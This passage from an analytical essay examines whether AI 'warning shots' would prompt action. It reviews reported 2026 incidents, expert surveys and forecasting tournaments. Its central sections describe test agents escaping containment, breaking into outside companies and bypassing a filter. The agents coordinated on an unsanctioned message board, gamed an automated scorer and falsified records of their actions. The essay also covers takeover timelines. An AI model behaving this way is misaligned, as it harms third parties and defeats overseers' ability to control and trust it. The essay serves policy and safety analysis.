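A severe pandemic may not lead governments to act on AI in time, because it could absorb their attention while AI development continued. It would be even harder to establish that AI had helped cause the pandemic. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or the influenza of 1918 came from, and a virus made with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. A developer's records could reveal the attacker's questions, but some developers may not keep records or may prefer to conceal the misuse. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors.

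Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, the public might want more AI, since doctors would probably be using it to develop treatments and vaccines. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have since done little to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases. The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

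That conclusion depends partly on what counts as adequate. The researchers want a halt to frontier development, which would probably require hostility to AI in general. Stricter controls on models that can help make biological weapons would require much less backlash, but still some proof that a model was involved. The pandemic is therefore more likely to serve as a warning about misuse than about superintelligence.

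### Agreeing in advance what would count

Gwern's circularity disappears if people define the event by what happens rather than by how they react to it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another forum discussion, suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree beforehand that a particular demonstration or incident would be a tipping point. They could commit to act if the event happened even if they thought it unlikely.

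For example, a government could commit to suspending larger training runs if an AI agent copies itself to outside computers against its developer's instructions and keeps running for a week. The suspension would start within a month and last until independent investigators had explained the cause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns against responding to an emergency with "shallow, local patches", so the commitment should require more than retraining the model until the behaviour stops.

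If the named event happened and the government explained it away, or accepted a patch instead of the suspension, people should stop counting on warning shots to make that government act. If the government kept its commitment, those who expect governments to dismiss warning shots should concede that one can work.

Anyone waiting for a warning shot also needs to decide when to stop expecting one, because an AI system that was biding its time would give no sign of it. Someone who expects visible failures before AI can do a month's skilled work unaided should give up that expectation if models reach that level without any such failure. If the recent pace continued, public models would get there around September 2027.

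## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of the warning-shot story

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The damage was limited, and many people called the first of these break-ins a warning shot. The response in the months that followed is the best evidence so far on whether a small AI incident moves people to prevent a larger one.

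### What the developers disclosed

According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, and it suspected a leading AI developer. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well two models, one of them an unreleased research model, could hack, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents escaped from their test environment on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

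The agents obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data from Hugging Face, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert during a hacking test, and the staff on call advised against stopping it. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired the faults it found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had escaped by the next day. Like the nuclear industry after the near miss at Davis-Besse, OpenAI had the information it needed but did not act on it in time.

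OpenAI at first described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding the solutions to a test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI and gave a stranger account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board, and they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. Some agents falsified records of what they had done. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent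 briefly considered alerting a person, and none did.

Parts of this account remain uncertain. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their inquiry also stopped at 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers, and outsiders know little about what happened there.

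OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) on 30 July, and later found a fourth from January. An outside company had built all four tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but by mistake they did.

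| Model | Harm | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
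| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). It withdrew that judgment in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding stronger signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

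Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no sign that the models had worked with other agents, pursued goals of their own or tried to conceal what they did. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious.

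Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems from a misconfigured test environment. In September, The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

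Late that month *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs on tasks that it could not solve any other way. At that rate a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so people can learn little about the danger from the total unless they also know how serious each episode was.

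Some episodes did reach the public. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites and breached an Australian government site. Parekh cites a report that the agents also sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June, bypassing a filter meant to block them. OpenAI's Sam Altman still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident.

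### Whether the models or the companies failed

Nate Soares had argued in his 2025 book that people would probably draw the wrong lesson from a survivable disaster, but he hoped they would draw the right one from this attack. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), he called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said heeding it would probably require global cooperation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described the attack as a wake-up call and expected more autonomous cyberattacks if development stayed on its present course.

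Kate Klonick, a law professor, disagreed in the online journal Lawfare a week after OpenAI's announcement. She accepted that the attack was real and that safety researchers could fairly claim vindication, but she objected to how OpenAI had described it. The company had disabled safeguards and failed to contain its models, yet its announcement emphasised how capable and determined they were. Klonick calls this "criti-hype", a term from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise its products. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point to the Associated Press. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he said investors who hear that a model is dangerous take it to mean that the model is powerful.

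Klonick's main concern was the laws that might follow. Legislators who think the machine was too powerful will want a switch to turn it off, while those who think the company was careless will want mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards and liability for harm to others. She also warned that a poor law would be hard to replace, as Europe's experience with website cookie notices suggests. She concluded that "Congress should regulate the door", meaning the one OpenAI had left open.

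OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this. The company could have stopped its agents at any time, but for 11 days after they escaped it did not know it needed to. Officials knew even less, so a shutdown order would have been no use to them. Anthropic also thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, called such cases "preventable security mistakes," not "autonomous rebellion."

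Accidental internet access does not explain everything, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators in the British tests had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Evidence published after Klonick's essay also made the models look worse, showing that OpenAI's agents had tampered with records and that Anthropic's model had carried on despite strong signs that it was attacking real targets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

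Anthropic found that its models recklessly pursued the tasks they were given. This falls between the other two readings, in which a model is either plotting to take over or a harmless tool that someone failed to secure. The models in Anthropic's four cases did not try to conceal their actions, but this is reassuring only about those cases, because OpenAI's agents did try to disguise theirs. Platformer argues that companies can be responsible for their models and still lack full control over them. If so, Klonick's audits and reporting rules are worth having whichever reading is right, but they would do little about Soares's worry that a more capable model might not be caught.

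### What Washington did, and what it had already begun

American politicians had started to act on advanced AI well before the July break-ins, so the break-ins cannot explain their first measures. In September 2025 two senators introduced a bill asking the Department of Energy to evaluate AI risks, including "loss-of-control" scenarios. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. That same month his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its best models from public use, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

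The Hugging Face attack gave the AI Kill Switch Act publicity, but the bill was drafted before the attack became public. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives within two days of OpenAI's announcement and named the attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the secretary of homeland security, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

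The bill would require developers to report only certain serious incidents, and only if these occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI would not have had to report the incident that the bill's sponsors cited. This supports Klonick's complaint that most existing and proposed rules do not cover what developers do with models internally.

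Some responses followed directly from the incidents. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned Altman to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported calls for new regulation from lawmakers of both parties. An industry coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed a shared system for reporting incidents involving AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

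The connection is looser for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. After the Hugging Face attack, Casar had asked only for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. His position hardened within two months, but other events that September, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, could also explain the change. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The September bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, as Newsweek reported.

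The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, went further than Congress because it could use powers it already had. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The request for incident records suggests that the break-ins shaped the investigation, even if they did not start it. Anthropic said the investigation could force significant changes to how it designs its models.

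Public opinion is harder to connect to the break-ins. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found majority support for the view in its title. One poll cannot show how many people held that view before July. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted a surge of public attention to AI risk in September, when Coxon resigned. By then people had been hearing about break-ins for weeks, so the effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of an insider's warning about extinction.

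The effect was clearer inside the industry. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Mills reports that the incidents led top AI executives to call for a slowdown. But a company that stops alone may achieve little. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one developer would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent, since its staff and computing power would mostly go to other developers.

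### The three claims and the eight criteria

The break-ins confirmed the first claim in the warning-shot story, that an incident short of catastrophe would come first. They did not show whether people would recognise what it meant and respond effectively. Someone who had given each of the three claims an 80 per cent chance should then have raised their estimate for the whole story from 51 to 64 per cent.

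Many people saw that the incidents mattered but disagreed about what had gone wrong, and Anthropic changed its own diagnosis between July and September. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier cases that officials largely ignored. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment, but did so in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July attack drew a response partly because leading developers themselves stressed its importance. The dramatic presentation that Klonick distrusts may therefore have made officials listen.

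Developers responded by strengthening their monitoring and test environments, which should make a repeat less likely, but another OpenAI agent still escaped on 20 September. It is too early to tell whether the larger danger has fallen.

The eight criteria for an effective warning shot give a similarly mixed result.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | The break-ins happened |
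| Timely | Unknown | It depends on how soon models could escape control for good |
| Visceral | Mostly not met | Few people outside the affected organisations felt any effect |
| Sudden | Partly met | The first announcement was a shock, but disclosures then continued for months |
| Unexpected | Partly met | Similar cases had come before, though not on this scale |
| Attributed to AI | Met | The developers identified their own models |
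| Producing backlash | Partly met | Politicians proposed bans, but Hugging Face's chief executive found the attack "mind-blowing" and thanked OpenAI's team |
| Met by an available response | Partly met | A shutdown bill was ready but did not cover incidents during tests |

The evidence from the 2026 incidents was excellent because companies ran the models and kept the transcripts, but the shock was mild because the incidents mostly harmed other organisations' servers. A pandemic started with AI's help would be nearly the reverse, causing great shock but leaving doubtful evidence of AI's role.

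Timing may matter most. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described the incident as more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Platformer quotes her as expecting that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, or by around the end of February 2027. This is her personal forecast, and the scale that puts the incident past halfway is also her own. If she is right, the next Congress will have about two months to act after it convenes in January.

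People who expect warning shots to produce laws can set a less demanding deadline of 21 July 2027, a year after OpenAI's announcement, because Congress passed its education law within a year of Sputnik. If Congress has passed no binding rule on how developers test and contain their models by then, people should stop counting on incidents of this size to produce one. If it passes a rule that covers internal tests, sceptics should accept that an incident without mass casualties can be enough to produce a law.

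### A bet with the definition written first

The AI researcher Leo Gao had set up a play-money prediction market titled *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* It stood at 18 per cent in December 2025, up from 16 per cent that April. Gao defined a warning shot as a single event that causes several major AI organisations to change direction sharply at the same time and put substantially more effort into alignment. A series of smaller events with a cumulative effect would not count, nor would an event that changed only one organisation.

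At least two of the organisations that changed had to come from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Anthropic is not on the list, so its alignment work after July would not count towards the two. Google and DeepMind are listed separately although one owns the other, so a single decision at Google might count twice. The rules also give the minimum as "at least two" organisations in one place and "more than 2" in another. Gao kept the right to settle ambiguous cases in the spirit of the question.

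On a strict reading, this definition points to "no". OpenAI made the clearest change of any listed organisation, but one organisation is not enough, and Meta and Google did not meet the test by confirming break-ins of their own. OpenAI's second pause also followed a separate escape in September, which makes it look like part of a cumulative change. Senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter asking the American government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. A more generous reader could count this, but signing a letter expresses a scientist's opinion and does not in itself redirect a laboratory's research.

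Other definitions give other answers. If a warning shot is any AI incident that a member of Congress cites when introducing a bill, one qualified within two days of OpenAI's announcement. No incident qualifies if the definition requires a death. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about 2026 and still disagree about whether a warning shot had occurred. A forecast of a warning shot is of little use without a definition, which should describe the outcome that matters to the person relying on the forecast. Gao's definition suits someone who hopes that developers will reform themselves, but it would not cover a law that forced them to.

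### Warning levels proposed before the break-ins

Another approach is to track warning signs continuously instead of waiting for a single decisive event. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed seven indicators:

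- scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that people did not intend
- manipulating vulnerable users or human operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in new situations
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

The paper found evidence that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use. The indicators alone would not have made July stand out, but the paper also defines a severity scale.

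| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
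| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale |

The Hugging Face attack is hard to assign to a level. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acquired resources without authorisation, falsified records and covertly worked to defeat the scorer. The case therefore shows at least three indicators, along with concealment and harm to another company. Together, these are most of the signs of Level 4. The missing sign is widespread incidents in real use, and the paper does not specify whether a case must show every sign. Level 5 does not fit because OpenAI contained the agents once it found them.

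The difficulty comes from assuming that a test's effects stay inside the test, which was reasonable in February. A scale based on where the damage occurs would put the Hugging Face attack well above Level 1 and would also treat Anthropic's break-ins as real incidents. The scale improves on Gao's definition because it can register a gradual build-up, which is how Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge. But it does not specify a fixed action for any level. Before the next such incident, a government that adopted it would need to decide how to classify tests that reach real systems and announce what it will do at Level 4.

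## Relying on average expert opinion

Few officials, investors or journalists have time to check a scaling law, audit a biology test and read the transcripts of a computer break-in. Many rely instead on the median answer from a survey, a forecast, or a respected researcher's "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. This is Keynes's third technique, going along with the majority.

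### Why averages can be accurate

Nobody is an expert on everything that bears on AI risk, so deferring to others is often sensible. A group can also be more accurate than its members. If each member has a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority in a group of 11 will be right 92 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 will almost always be right.

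Real forecasts show the effect too. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

How much averaging helps depends on how closely people's errors are related. If each person's error has variance σ², any two errors have correlation ρ, and n people take part, the error of their average has variance

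σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If respondents' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the error of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of respondents, n, grows, but if ρ is 0.2, the variance of the average never falls below a fifth of the variance for one person. The largest survey discussed here had 2,778 respondents, and at that correlation their average would be no more accurate than the average of five people whose errors were independent.

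### A crowd that follows its first two members

People's errors become correlated when they learn one another's conclusions without the reasons. Suppose people in a line must each say whether a model is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and hears the answers of everyone earlier in the line.

The first person to answer goes by their own evidence. If the second person's evidence conflicts with the first answer, the two cancel out, and we can assume the second person then goes by their own evidence. Others can therefore infer both people's evidence from their answers. If the first two agree, a third person whose evidence points the other way is outnumbered and should follow them. The third person would give the same answer whatever their evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from it and also follows the first two, as does everyone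 after. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

Economists call this an information cascade. The first two people are both right 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), both wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and in disagreement otherwise. Since disagreement only restarts the process, the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability

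9 / (9 + 49) ≈ 16 per cent

The error rate is the same for a hundred people or a million. It is lower than the 30 per cent for one person alone, but twice the rate for 11 people who vote without hearing one another. An outsider who sees a thousand people agree has only two people's worth of evidence, so the shared answer is about five times as likely to be right as wrong.

Everyone in the line acts reasonably, and one well-informed person can break the cascade. If everyone knows that a newcomer's evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, the newcomer has reason to contradict the crowd, and those who follow will weigh their own evidence again. A survey median or a p(doom) estimate makes a cascade more likely because people see the conclusion without the reasons for it.

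### What 2,778 researchers answered in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15 per cent replied. They kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views, and when they checked for bias in who answered, they found no large one. Respondents filled in the survey separately, so no cascade could start within it, though they may have picked up one another's opinions earlier.

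Grace and colleagues gave different wordings of the same question to different people at random.

| Probability that people gave | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

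Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should be no higher than the probability from AI advances overall, yet the median estimate was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves, but the group's answer depended on which danger the wording brought to mind.

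The choice of average also matters. Half the respondents to the first question gave 5 per cent or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. An official who trusts all respondents equally and wants to know the expected harm should use the mean, which is more than three times the median that people usually quote.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could take over every occupation by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents expected the first milestone in 17 years when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but their answers implied 34 years when the question named a year and asked for the probability.

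The most extreme case is a related survey of the public, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. That is roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. They gave the low estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' expertise might reduce this effect, but don't know by how much. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

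The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was about 50 per cent when researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk an adapted version of the first question. The audience had chosen to attend, and the event took place more than two years after the survey.

People tend to leave out these caveats when they quote the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Its evidence includes a public statement with hundreds of signatures, the personal estimates of a few leaders, and the finding that 38 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. This is good evidence that concern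 is widespread, but the other 62 per cent of those researchers gave a lower chance, so it is not good evidence that the field agrees.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The 2022 tournament was meant to improve on surveys by having people argue. For four months, 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, exchanged forecasts and reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups differed most over AI. Specialists put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

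Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

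The tournament's format may also be to blame. Participants who discussed it online recalled waiting more than a week for replies and struggling with hastily written notes. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

This is the opposite of a cascade, since people heard the majority view and ignored it. But when two camps do not converge, their average depends mainly on how many of each the organisers recruit. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. If everyone gave their own group's figure, the median of a 100-person panel would be 20 per cent with 60 concerned members and 0.12 per cent with 40. The two groups were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent,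 when asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, so part of their dispute was about timing and what counts as a catastrophe.

### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. In green technology, however, both groups overestimated how fast hydrogen would become cheap.

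Averaging could not correct these errors, because most forecasters had erred in the same direction. Across all the questions, even the median forecast did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risk, so the scores do not show whether to believe those who were more worried about it or those who were less worried.

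Later surveys have also predicted slower progress than has occurred. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In 2025, members of a new expert panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60 per cent, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes their wide disagreement, with a quarter of them at about 81 per cent and another quarter at 30. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

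One early success does not refute the panel's forecast of even odds by 2050, but progress was also faster than its next forecast implied. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts predicted that the best time horizon for 80 per cent success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured one at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

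### Forecasting what other experts will think

The same panel expects artificial general intelligence around 2050, but its members were predicting one another's opinions, like the readers in Keynes's newspaper contest. The institute asked them for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and for the year in which this would happen. The median expert gave 80 per cent and, if it happens, 2050.

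The institute itself misread the answers to an earlier question of this kind. It first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance, when it had asked them what share of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert certain that 23 per cent of colleagues would choose "rapid" could still think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

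*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Sharing reasons guards against a cascade, and anonymity reduces the influence of famous names. But the final answers are not independent, so agreement in the last round should count for less than the same agreement in the first.

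Assuming no new safeguards, the 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, and forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues point out this difference and describe their figures as a summary of beliefs, but a headline of "10 per cent chance of catastrophe" would leave it out.

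### Individual warnings in late 2026

People's personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), became news after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported rising public interest in p(doom). The best-known estimates refer to different events.

| Who | Event | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
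| Jacob Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI kills everyone | The end of the decade | "Could" |
| Paul Christiano, September | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Paul Christiano, November | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |

Hubinger's figure comes from *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware. Christiano's September statement comes from *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), and Forbes Australia reported his November remark.

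These four statements do not all support one estimate. A takeover might not kill everyone, and a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10 per cent over ten years comes to about 3 per cent over three. Christiano gave no number, so readers cannot tell whether he would call 3 per cent "high". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, so his warning is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

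Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how Coxon's post prompted others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to speak up. They may have been following him or disclosing what they already thought. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express more fear in private. If he is right, the earlier, milder statements were poor evidence of what insiders believed, and people should not count the later warnings as new findings because they revealed opinions insiders already held.

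Expert opinion also ranges far beyond these examples. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. With estimates this far apart, anyone who defers to a respected expert has to decide which expert to follow.

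### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

Researchers who have studied AI safety as a community trace much of it to overlapping groups interested in existential risk, the distant future and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Members meet through online forums, career advice, forecasting projects and prize competitions. In 2022 many of their projects shared a funder, the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. A common funder can make a field's output more uniform without changing anyone's mind, by funding work on some questions and not others.

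Selection into a field can produce agreement even among people who judge independently. Suppose that 1,000 people read the case for extreme AI risk and 100 find it convincing. If half of those convinced join the field, but only 1 in 100 of the rest do, the field will have 50 believers and 9 doubters. About 85 per cent of its members will accept an argument that 90 per cent of readers found unconvincing. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

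Selection could work the other way among people who build AI, since people who fear it have a reason to choose other work. Specialists may also simply know more. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic safety concepts. Either learning about the risk raises people's estimates or people who already have high estimates learn more about it, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which.

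Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI risk for unstated shared assumptions. They found that many treated the arrival of uncontrollable AI as something to calculate, and several cited a survey by Grace and colleagues for the date of human-level AI. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers carry an "aura" of objectivity, which casts authors as experts and implies a duty to act. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

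The warning about numbers fits how people have used the 2023 survey. The criticism about chips and investment applies less well to the wider field, because Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic databases, in September 2024. Much of the work on AI risk appears elsewhere, including Epoch AI's studies of chip supply and construction times. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out some scientific views. They also infer the numbers' effect on readers from the texts, without testing it.

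### Whether loud disagreement is enough

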